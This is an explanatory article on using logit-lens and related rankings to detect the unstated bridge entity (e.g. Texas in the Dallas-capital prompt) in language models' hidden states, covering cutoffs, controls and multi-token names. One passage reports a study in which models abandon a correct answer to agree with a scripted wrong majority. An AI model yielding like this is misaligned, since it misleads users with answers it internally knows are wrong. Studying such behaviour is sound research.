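# Logit lens and tuned lens ranks as measures of the bridge entity in two-hop recall

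## What would it mean for the bridge entity to be present in a model's hidden states?

Two-hop recall is the task of answering a question that requires two remembered facts, when the question does not name the entity that links them (the bridge entity). For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Large language models often answer such questions in one word, without writing out any steps. It is hard to tell from the answer alone whether they also go through Texas, since it would be "Austin" either way. Researchers therefore convert the numbers a model holds partway through its computation into a ranking of words and check how high "Texas" ranks. The logit lens and the tuned lens are two tools for producing such rankings.

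The Dallas question has become a stock example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) used the same prompt with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model whose internals anyone can inspect.

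*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation in which each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object. A two-hop prompt joins (e1, r1, e2) to (e2, r2, e3), and the shared entity e2 is the bridge entity.

| Symbol | Role | Dallas prompt | Example from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | starting entity | Dallas | "Superstition" |
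| r1 | first relation | state containing | singer |
| e2 | bridge entity | Texas | Stevie Wonder |
| r2 | second relation | capital | mother |
| e3 | answer | Austin | Lula |

If each relation is a function, then e2 = r1(e1) and e3 = r2(r1(e1)). The prompt refers to e2 only by a descriptive mention, a phrase such as "the state containing Dallas" that identifies Texas without naming it. The corresponding one-hop prompt, "the capital of Texas is", has the same answer but requires only one fact.

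### From a prompt to a next word

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model represents each token of the prompt internally as a vector, which is a list of numbers. This list has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 2,560 in Gemma-3-4B-it.

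Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 34 in Gemma-3-4B-it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. In "the state containing Dallas", the vector at "Dallas" can therefore include information from the earlier words, but the vector at "containing" can't include anything about Dallas.

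A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. If h₀ is the starting vector for a token and u₁, u₂ and so on are the updates, the vector at the top of a model with L layers is

h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L

and the vector halfway up is the same sum, cut short. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state, and the sequence of hidden states up the layers is the residual stream. One can picture a whole run of the model as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer.

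At the top of every column, the model predicts the next token, even in the middle of the prompt, where that token is already given. A normalization step first rescales the last hidden state to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one set of weights per vocabulary token, then turns the rescaled state into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

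### Words in an unfinished vector

The model applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied it to the hidden states of GPT-2's intermediate layers and named the method the logit lens. The results mostly made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave gibberish, but later ones gave words of the right general sort, then better guesses, and the ranking was often close to the model's final one well before the last layer. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive".

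The additive structure explains a good part of this. If each layer adds a little to a running sum, and the finished sum is readable as words, an unfinished sum may be readable too, though this isn't guaranteed. As nostalgebraist pointed out, one can imagine a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. The vectors would keep all their information, but applying the unembedding matrix to them would produce nonsense. Real transformers are less likely to do this because leaving a vector alone is the easiest thing for an additive layer to learn, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones.

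The same post includes an early example of the logit lens missing information that the model uses. In a passage that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", even though the logit lens ranked the word low at that position until the last few layers. GPT-2 must have stored the word somewhere to copy it, but the lens, applied at a single position, did not show it. For this reason, nostalgebraist described the lens as giving a partial view.

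That first use of the lens tracked the model's final guess as it formed. Two-hop research instead uses the lens to look for a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the correct output.

### Readable, about to come out, or in use

Suppose a lens ranks "Texas" near the top somewhere in the Dallas grid. Saying that Texas is "present" there could mean that its name can be read from the hidden state, that the model is about to output it, or that the model uses it to work out the answer. Researchers easily confuse these claims, but each can be true without the others.

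A lens measures only how readable a word is from a hidden state, and a word can be readable before the model has identified the entity. Zahedi and colleagues labeled every cell of the Dallas grid with the top word under the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a relative of the logit lens that accounts for how the layers above usually transform a vector. At "containing", one token before the city, the top word through most of the upper layers is a state: Maryland, then Florida, then Arizona. The prompt has not yet named a city, so these can only be guesses at the kind of thing under discussion. At the final "is", Illinois ranks first at several layers before Texas does, at layer 25. A state's name in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model has resolved *which* state, unless the right state ranks better than a control entity, a wrong state scored in the same way.

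Being about to be output is a stronger condition than being readable. The two coincide at the top layer, where the logit lens is the model's output step, but they can differ at lower layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, though the next thing the model had to write was the rest of "crookedly". In two-hop recall, imminent output of the bridge entity is not a good sign either. Gemma-3-4B-it answered 25 of the 46 U.S. city prompts correctly in the *MicroLens* tests and 30 of 51 prompts about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it gave the bridge entity as the answer without making the second hop, such as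 "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich.

Saying that a model uses the bridge entity is a causal claim. If the model computes "Austin" from an internal representation of Texas, then replacing that representation with California's, with the prompt unchanged, should produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku and got "Sacramento". Ranking words with a lens does not test for this kind of effect. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) rely on the logit lens for most of their analysis, but they grant that its signals alone do not guarantee causal use, so they add interventions. A model may also depend on something that no lens turns into a word.

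### Two places to look

A hidden state belongs to one token, so anyone who scores the bridge entity has to choose which token's hidden state to read. Two choices are most common. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues read the last token of the descriptive mention, which in the Dallas prompt is "Dallas". Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, read the last token of e1 and the last token of the prompt, "is". *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses the same two positions for questions of up to four hops.

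One reason to look for Texas at "Dallas" is that attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, and "Dallas" is the first token at which the model has read everything that determines Texas. Earlier research also found that the last token of a name tends to collect what the model has stored about the thing named. In this prompt, e1 and the descriptive mention end at the same token, but in other prompts they don't. A prompt from Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, begins "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born". There e1 ends at "Johansson" and the description ends at "born", the first token at which the model has read which fact about her it needs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies a model trained for the purpose, looks for the bridge entity at the token for the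 first relation and for the answer at the token for the second.

The argument for looking at the last token is that the model predicts the answer there. Anything the model computes at "Dallas" can affect that prediction only if attention carries it forward to "is", whether as Texas, as Austin already, or as something we have no name for.

The model is predicting different things at the two positions. At "Dallas", the prompt's next word is "is", but Gemma-3-4B-it's top prediction is a comma, so "Texas" competes with punctuation and small function words. At "is", the model correctly predicts "Austin", so "Texas" competes with the answer. "Texas" is not the correct next word at either position, so ranking it highly does not help a lens predict the next word. Because "Dallas, Texas" is a common string, "Texas" may well be the model's prediction for the word after the comma, and some of its readability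 at "Dallas" could come from that association rather than from the question.

### The direct link from Dallas to Austin

A model could also produce "Austin" without going through Texas. If its training text often mentioned Dallas and Austin together, it may have stored a direct link between them. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as merging the chain r1, r2 into one composite relation from e1 to e3. One example is a question about where the maker of Fanta has its headquarters. "Fanta" and "Atlanta" occur together 25,834 times in the copy of Wikipedia used in the paper, so a model can probably answer without going through Coca-Cola. For a question that leads from Jerry Rivers to Donald Trump through Rivers's country, the count is zero. In more than two thirds of 3,000 multi-hop questions,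 the start and end entities occurred together at least once.

Co-occurrence shows that a model could have memorized a direct link, but the evidence that models do so is weaker. Ju and colleagues compared the neurons that matter most for a multi-hop question with those that matter for its component facts, in the open model GPT-J. The overlap was smaller where the end points co-occurred more than ten times (2.89 against 3.41), as expected if the model used a shortcut, but both scores were very low. Shortcuts can also cause errors when someone edits a single fact. If an edit changes the next Olympic host from Japan to France, a model that goes through the country should now name Europe as the continent, while a model with a direct link will still answer "Asia". Ju and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the failures in such editing to shortcuts.

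Researchers have kept the shortcut out of experiments in two ways. Biran and colleagues delete part of the prompt and drop the question if the model still answers correctly. For example, they discard "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that says "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". The second deletion catches cases where the model ignores e1 and gives a popular answer of the right type. For LLaMA 2 7B, the filter removed about 11,400 of 82,020 questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues instead searched a collection of 4.8 billion documents and kept only the 7,232 questions whose e1 and e3 never appeared in the same document. When the best models could recall both facts separately, they still composed them about 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. Models can therefore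 do two-hop recall without a memorized link, but their success depends heavily on the type of bridge entity.

Dallas and Austin are two large cities in one state, so they would almost certainly fail the document test. A direct link is therefore quite likely in the field's standard example, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku has both a route through Texas and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. The effects of the two routes add together in the output, so "Texas" can rank first at some layer while part of the support for "Austin" comes from the direct route.

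## How does a lens give the bridge entity a rank, and where should the threshold lie?

To find the rank of "Texas" at one token and one layer with the logit lens, a researcher

1. takes the hidden state h at the readout position,
2. applies the model's final normalization,
3. multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W to get the logits,
4. converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and
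5. finds "Texas" in the list and counts the tokens that score higher.

The rank is that count plus one. The full list is softmax(W · norm(h)). The J-lens is the same, except that it multiplies h by a matrix for its layer before normalizing.

The normalization in most recent models divides h by a measure of its size and then scales each entry by a learned weight. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that the division multiplies all the logits by the same factor and that the softmax never changes their order. A researcher who only wants ranks can therefore skip the division and the softmax, but probabilities depend on both.

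### Rank and probability

Suppose a vocabulary had only five tokens, and a lens gave them these logits:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Doubled logit | Probability after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 4 | 49.0% | 8 | 66.4% |
| city | 3.5 | 29.7% | 7 | 24.4% |
| Texas | 3 | 18.0% | 6 | 9.0% |
| Austin | 1 | 2.4% | 2 | 0.2% |
| is | 0 | 0.9% | 0 | 0.0% |

"Texas" has rank 3. To get its probability, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result for "Texas" by the total, which gives 20.1 / 111.5, or 18%. Doubling all the logits leaves "Texas" in third place but halves its probability to 9%, because the two tokens above it now take a larger combined share.

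Layers and models differ in how far apart their logits lie. A change in probability from one layer to the next may therefore show only that the distribution has become more or less peaked. Rank avoids this problem but ignores the size of the gaps between logits. If only the logit for "Dallas" rose, from 4 to 6, "Texas" would still be third, but its probability would fall to 4.4%. Far down a real list, where thousands of tokens can have almost the same logit, a tiny change in logit can move a token by thousands of places.

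Both measures have variants that are easier to average over many prompts. The log-probability of "Texas" is −1.71 before the doubling and −2.41 after it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues built their entity recall score on log-probabilities, which keep a few very confident prompts from dominating the mean. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank, so it is 1/3 in both cases. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) uses the mean reciprocal rank to follow the bridge entity during training. The reciprocal rank is sensitive almost only to changes near the top of the list. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers it by 0.5, but a fall from rank 100 to rank 1,000 lowers it by only 0.009. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use the logarithm of the rank instead, so every tenfold fall changes the measure by the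 same amount.

Raw curves can also be informative. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* plots probabilities by layer and places the start of the second hop at the layer where the second relation's probability starts to fall and the answer's starts to rise. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) tracks ranks in a similar way. For example, when a model looks up a place's capital, the place first climbs the ranking and then sinks as the capital overtakes it, so the two curves form an X. This pattern is less likely to occur by chance than one good rank, because two words have to move in the right order.

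### From a rank to a yes or no

Most researchers also want to report the share of prompts for which the bridge entity was readable, which requires a cutoff. The strictest cutoff is rank 1. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* comes close to adopting it as a naming convention, since it refers to a hidden state by its top token under the logit lens. Rank 1 is hard to reach on two-hop prompts in ordinary English, because the bridge entity has to rank above the words that the model is about to predict.

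Zahedi and colleagues count an entity as readable if it is in the top five. In their Dallas grid, the J-lens has "Texas" in the top five at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 of 34, but "Texas" does not rank first until layer 28. The first hop therefore appears at layer 6 or layer 28 of the same run, depending on the cutoff. Other papers use looser cutoffs. Gong and colleagues use the top ten, *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses the top 15 for the names of clubs, and Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, use the top 100.

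*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* counts an entity as recovered if the lens ranks it in the top k at any layer, and defines pass@k as the fraction of entities recovered. To avoid relying on one value of k, the paper computes pass@k for many values, plots it against log k and takes the area under the curve. It normalizes the area so that a lens that always ranked the entity first would score 1.

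A small example shows what the area measures. Suppose that the best ranks on three prompts are 1, 10 and 1,000, and that k runs from 1 to 1,000. Then pass@k is 1/3 until k reaches 10 and 2/3 from there until k reaches 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 1 to 10 takes up a third of the width, so the area is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.56. This is really an average of the logarithm of the best rank, turned around and rescaled. The same three ranks give quite different results under the other measures:

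| Measure | Used in | Score for ranks 1, 10 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the top 5 | Zahedi and colleagues | 33% |
| Share in the top 10 | Gong and colleagues | 67% |
| Share in the top 100 | Ni and Zou | 67% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* | 0.37 |
| Negative median of log₁₀ rank | Rohweder and colleagues | −1 |
| Area under pass@k (k from 1 to 1,000) | Gurnee and colleagues | 0.56 |

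Some papers report the first layer at which the entity passes the cutoff, as Zahedi and colleagues do with the median over prompts. A looser cutoff can make this layer earlier but not later, so first layers from two papers are comparable only if the cutoffs match. The measure also does not capture later changes in rank. In the Dallas grid, "Texas" ranks first at layer 28, drops below "is" at layer 31 and ranks first again at layer 32.

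A first-layer measure is especially vulnerable to false hits, because a single one in an early layer determines the result. *Layer-Order Inversion* uses Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model continue the text. The paper records the earliest layer whose continuation names the entity. Continuations from shallow layers are noisy and sometimes contain the right name by accident, so the paper reports its results with and without a filter for noisy text.

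### How often would a wrong word pass?

Searching many layers makes any cutoff easier to pass. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If the rankings were random, a given token would be in the top 100 at one layer with a probability of 100/128,256, or 0.08%. The probability that it is in the top 100 at one or more of the 32 layers is at most 32 times as high, or 2.5%, even if the layers are not independent. Searching ten token positions in the prompt as well would raise this bound to 25%.

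Gong and colleagues compute such a baseline by shuffling the ranking at each layer and checking whether the right concept appears in the top ten at any layer of a middle band. Even when the right concept is in the ranking at every layer, it reaches the top ten after shuffling only 0.14% to 0.33% of the time, depending on the model.

Beating a random baseline proves very little, because the words in a real ranking are not in random order. The wrong states in the Dallas grid showed that a model can rank states highly before it has selected one. In the *MicroLens* tests, a wrong state was in the top five at the last token for up to 16% of the U.S. prompts at a single layer. With random rankings, the figure would be a few thousandths of a percent. The wrong state never made the top five at the city token, so meeting the same cutoff is much stronger evidence at "Dallas" than at "is".

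*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favors some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network. If the lens favors "Texas" in some model, the word will rank well even on prompts that have nothing to do with Texas.

A control entity can correct for both effects if it is not systematically rarer or more common than the bridge. Zahedi and colleagues use a wrong state from another prompt in the same set as the control. "California" is then the control for Dallas in one comparison and the correct bridge for Oakland in another, so any advantage it has across all prompts tends to cancel out. They use a stricter control in a different experiment, which tests answers rather than bridges. When a question has several plausible wrong answers, they score the one the lens ranks highest.

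### A complete protocol

*Silent Dissent* combines these precautions. Ni and Zou tested whether a language model that gives in to a wrong majority still represents the fact behind its original answer. The model first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted "peers" then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. Nobody mentions the bridge entity, Spain. Ni and Zou read it at the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer begins.

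They score an entity by the first token of each of its content words, which are words of at least three letters, excluding uninformative ones such as "University" and "Republic". The entity's rank is the best rank among these tokens in the full vocabulary. If two of the entities in a comparison share a token, it counts for neither. For example, "South" would be excluded if South Korea were the bridge and South Africa the control. If an entity has no tokens left, the prompt is excluded from the statistics for that entity. This can exclude many prompts. In one category, where the bridge is a university and the answer is its city, 23% of the bridges share all their content words with the answer.

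Ni and Zou use a score called hit@100, which is 1 at each layer where the bridge's rank is 100 or better and 0 otherwise. They subtract the same score for a control bridge, drawn at random from another fact in the same category that the model can recall, and average the difference over a band of layers and then over prompts. If Spain were in the top 100 at seven of eight layers and the control at one, the prompt would score 0.75. Because the score is averaged over layers, a single layer where the bridge ranks high by chance adds little, whereas under pass@k it would count as a full success.

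The control was necessary. On the development data for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the control bridge was in the top 100 in 2% to 5% of cases, compared with a chance rate of at most 0.08% for a single token.

Ni and Zou chose the band on development prompts and recorded it before they ran any test prompts for that model. No bridge entity appeared in both sets. They had originally planned to use the top ten, but no layer of Qwen3.5-4B qualified under that rule, so they switched to the top 100 before the first test. The results for models that gave in to their peers show how much the choice matters:

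| Model | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 | Bridge's rank better than control's by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Three of the four models would seem to have no trace of the bridge if the cutoff were the top ten, but all four have one when it is the top 500. A looser cutoff is not always better, however. Qwen3.5-4B's score drops from 0.85 with the top 100 to 0.70 with the top 500. A bridge in the top 100 is also in the top 500, so the score can only have fallen because the control passed more often.

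The last column compares the two ranks directly on a logarithmic scale, without a cutoff. It shows a preference for the right bridge even in Llama, where the top-100 score was close to zero. The cutoff can also affect comparisons between lenses. For Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, the J-lens scored well above the logit lens with a top-100 cutoff. Without a cutoff, that advantage disappeared for Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly for Gemma.

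The choice of band can matter just as much. Ni and Zou's original rule for choosing layers picked only layer 62 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, where the top-100 score was 0.73. The two lenses gave the same reading that close to the output, leaving nothing to compare, so Ni and Zou wrote a new rule. It picked layers 52 to 55, where the score was 0.22. Registering a band in advance prevents researchers from choosing the layers that best suit them after seeing the test results, but a different band might still have given a very different score.

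No single cutoff is right for every model and lens. It is best to choose one on separate prompts, subtract a control, and check that the conclusion holds at other cutoffs and when ranks are compared directly. Without these steps, a statement that the bridge entity "reached the top 100" is hard to interpret.

### Names of more than one token

So far, "Texas" has been a single token, but most names are longer. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) reports that 87% of the names in a standard collection of labeled text take two or more tokens in the vocabulary of the open Pythia models, with a median of three. The unembedding matrix has no entry for a whole multi-token name, so a lens can't rank it directly.

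An entity is usually scored by its first token. *Retrieved but Not Read* broadens this slightly by taking the best rank among a set of possible first tokens for each club. With either method, different entities can get the same score because they share a first token. Gong and colleagues note, for example, that "Black" could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) mostly restricts its analysis to entities with distinct first tokens but warns that some collisions may remain.

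Rohweder and colleagues found that in six of a widely used set of 47 relations, more than a quarter of the possible answers shared a first token with another answer. The figure was 61% for people's mothers, 58% for their fathers and 45% for their universities, where 29 of 69 names began with "University". A high rank for "University" shows that the model expects a university, but gives almost no evidence of which one. A control entity exposes this problem only if its first token differs from the bridge entity's, because two identical scores would cancel out. Ni and Zou remove shared tokens for this reason.

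Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of name length using 126 multi-hop prompts whose unspoken intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens often ranked single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as the names got longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not help. For one prompt about photosynthesis, the closest result from the J-lens was the fragment "phot".

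The same paper introduces the template lens, which has a direction for each whole word on a list of about 12,700. To build the direction for a word w, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that lead up to w and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last token, which gives a vector μ_w for each layer. The direction is then

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

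where μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. The score for w is the dot product of t_w with the hidden state.

On the 126 prompts, the template lens did about equally well at every name length and only slightly worse than the J-lens on single tokens. But in early layers it sometimes skips the intermediate concept and shows the final answer, and it ranks a few words highly on texts where they seem irrelevant. Its ranks also need a different threshold, because by chance a word is as likely to be in the top ten of a list of 12,700 as in the top 100 of Llama's vocabulary.

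The template lens's biggest limitation may be its fixed list of concepts. Gong and colleagues expanded the list to 38,400 concepts and tested the lens on 2,400 fill-in prompts with five models. The right concept was in the top ten only 21.7% of the time, mainly because only 25.7% of the right concepts were on the list. When they added the missing concepts by hand, the success rate rose to between 67.5% and 80.8%. Their own method, Concept Lens, doesn't need a fixed list. It takes promising first tokens from the J-lens, has the model complete them into full names, and compares a vector for each name with the original hidden state. This raised the success rate from 21.7% to 36.6%.

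In the completion step, the models produced the full name in 89.9% of cases when given the prompt and the correct first token. First tokens may therefore be less ambiguous in context than they look in isolation. But the prompt contains enough information to identify the concept, so the models may be working it out again from the prompt instead of reading the hidden state.

An entity can also be identified from a hidden state without token scores. Morand and colleagues trained a short instruction vector for each layer that makes a model write out the name a hidden state represents. Without any surrounding text, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, while one of them reproduced 9% of random three-token sequences. However, the models had just read these names, which makes the task easier than recovering a bridge entity that the prompt never mentions.

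Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, compares hidden states directly. Shi measures the distance between the state at the end of a descriptive mention and the state after the model reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about" followed by the name. To interpret this distance, Shi compares it with the distance to a second entity. For example, after ordinary training on a changed fact, the state in Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before training.

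Many experiments leave out long names. Zahedi and colleagues used only single-token words, as did Gurnee and colleagues in their main comparison of lenses. This restriction favors short, common names, including those of many countries and U.S. states. Countries were also unusually easy bridge entities for the models that Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested. Lens results for such bridges may therefore be a poor guide to results for books, people or universities.

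## What did the first large test with the raw logit lens find?

In February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues published the first large study that used the logit lens to look for bridge entities. They tested Meta's open LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the study's scores. For example, *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) applies them to models that store their weights at lower precision to save memory.

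For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", Yang and colleagues tested whether the score for "Stevie" was higher than in a similar prompt that does not describe Stevie Wonder. This measure is relative rather than absolute, with no cutoff such as the top five or top 100. They found fairly strong evidence that the models make the first hop and weaker evidence that they use the result.

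### The entity recall score

The entity recall score of a bridge entity at layer l is

EntRec = log [softmax(W · norm(h))] for the first token of the entity's name

where h is the hidden state after layer l at the last token of the descriptive mention, and the expression in brackets is the logit lens. In other words, it is the logarithm of the probability that the logit lens gives to "Stevie" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". The score is never above zero, and a higher score means stronger recall. Yang and colleagues left out the bias term that some models add to their logits, because it often reflects how common a token is.

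At the last layer, the score is the model's own log-probability of "Stevie" as the next token after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'".

### 45,595 prompts of 52 types

For the test, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called TwoHopFact from Wikidata, a collaboratively edited database of facts. They wrote one template for each kind of description, such as "the singer of '…'", and one for each second relation, such as "The mother of … is". Putting a description into a relation template gives a two-hop prompt, such as "The mother of the singer of '…' is". Using the name of the described entity instead gives the matching one-hop prompt. The dataset has 45,595 such pairs of 52 types. The largest type, which covers the country where a video game's developer has its headquarters, makes up about 8% of the pairs, and every type has at least 30.

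Many of the facts are obscure, such as who founded the company behind the video game *Armour-Geddon* or who the actress Malaika Arora's mother-in-law is. The one-hop prompt names the bridge entity, so a model has to supply only the second fact. Even so, all three models completed it correctly in only 17,231 cases, or 38%.

A few prompts, by contrast, have answers that are too easy to guess. One asks in which country the president of Somalia was born, and the answer is Somalia. Another asks who founded the organization led by chief executive Vasily Levanov, and the answer is Levanov. Yang and colleagues removed cases where the bridge entity matched the starting entity, but they didn't filter out prompts that allow shortcuts to the answer, which Yang, Kassner and colleagues later did.

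### Changing the description

For each two-hop prompt, Yang and colleagues made two altered versions that no longer describe the bridge entity:

| Version | Start of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | The mother of the singer of "Superstition" |
| Entity substitution | The mother of the singer of "Thriller" |
| Relation substitution | The mother of a plagiarist of "Superstition" |

For each version, they computed the score for "Stevie" at the end of the description, then counted how often the score was higher in the original. If the description made no difference, this would happen about half the time.

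A prompt counts as a success if the score is higher in the original than after the substitution, however small the difference. For example, a prompt that scored −9 in the original and −11 after the substitution would count, although the lens would give "Stevie" a probability of only 0.012% in the original. The frequency of successes therefore measures how consistently the right description favors the bridge entity, but not how strongly, or whether the entity ranks near the top.

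The two substitutions rule out different explanations. "Superstition" and "Stevie Wonder" often occur together, so the title alone may raise the score for "Stevie", even if the words "the singer of" have no effect. Entity substitution can't exclude this, because it removes the title. Relation substitution keeps the title, so an association with it should raise the score in both versions. However, relation substitution sometimes changes the token at which the lens is applied. For example, if "the city where [person] was born" becomes "the city where [person] never visited", the comparison is between a hidden state at "born" and one at "visited".

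### Results for the first hop

The table gives the highest frequency at any layer. Layers are numbered from zero, so the last layers of the three models are 31, 39 and 79.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity substitution, peak frequency | 0.71 (layer 31) | 0.72 (layer 39) | 0.78 (layer 79) |
| Relation substitution, peak frequency | 0.63 (layer 20) | 0.64 (layer 36) | 0.76 (layer 75) |
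| Types with a peak above 0.8, entity substitution | 18 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Types with a peak above 0.8, relation substitution | 21 of 52 | 27 of 52 | 38 of 52 |

With so many prompts, these frequencies are too far above 0.5 to be due to chance. They also rise with model size. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is substantial evidence of the first hop and that it becomes stronger in larger models. The gap between the two substitutions shrinks from 0.08 in the 7B model to 0.02 in the 70B model. This suggests that the largest model responds to the whole description, not just the title, although the two peaks come from different layers.

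Results differed widely between types, which the averages don't show. Eleven types passed 0.8 for every model and both substitutions. One of the strongest types, about the president of the country with a given national anthem, had peaks of 0.97, 0.92 and 1.0 under entity substitution and 0.87, 0.87 and 0.89 under relation substitution. But this type has only 38 prompts, and their bridge entities are countries, for which Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found the highest rates of successful composition.

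The entity-substitution peaks are all at the last layer, so they can be measured from the model's ordinary output, without a lens. The 7B model's peak of 0.71 shows that it is usually more likely to write "Stevie" directly after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". The model must have identified the singer to some extent by then, but the peak doesn't show at which layer. The relation-substitution peaks are more informative about this because they are at intermediate layers, where only a lens can provide a score. However, the 7B model's relation-substitution peak is the lowest of the six.

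### Does the score measure recall?

Yang and colleagues checked the entity recall score with a control experiment on the 7B model. A person's name can follow a description and a comma, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". If the score measures recall, raising it should make the name more likely after the comma. They slightly changed the hidden state at the end of the description, in the direction that raised the score fastest. In most middle and late layers, this made the first word of the name, such as "Stevie", more likely in more than half of the prompts.

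This is good evidence that the score is connected to something the model uses when it writes the name, but weaker evidence about two-hop recall, where the model has to use the entity without naming it. A direction could make the word "Stevie" more likely two tokens later and still not affect which mother the model gives as its answer.

### A test of the second hop

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use the bridge entity by comparing their answers to the two-hop prompt with their answers to the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If a model works out the singer and then recalls his mother, stronger recall of the singer should bring the two answers closer together.

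They measured closeness with the consistency score,

C = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂), with H(q, p) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p₂ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop and the one-hop prompt, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives little probability to tokens that the other considers likely. The score does not depend on the correct answer. If a model has a false belief about who Stevie Wonder's mother is, it can still be consistent by giving the same wrong name twice.

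A higher score does not always mean closer agreement. Suppose the one-hop prompt gives two names probabilities of 70% and 30%. The score is −0.61 if the two-hop prompt gives the same probabilities, but −0.58 if it gives 80% and 20%. A change that only makes the model more confident in its leading answer can therefore raise the score. Yang and colleagues considered two standard measures without this property, the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, but rejected them because their entropy terms could mask the signal.

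They also tested the score by adding hints to the prompt. When the text first stated that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, consistency in the 7B model was much higher than without the hint. It was lower on average when the text also stated the mother's name, which the model could then copy. This order is expected if the score reflects how much the model relies on its own knowledge of Stevie Wonder.

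The test itself works as follows:

1. Take the hidden state h at the end of the description at one layer, and compute the gradient of the entity recall score. This is the direction in which a small change to h raises the score fastest.
2. Replace h with h + α · gradient, where α is a small number, and let the layers above run as usual.
3. Compute how the consistency score changes as α increases from zero.
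4. Count the prompt as a success if the consistency score goes up.

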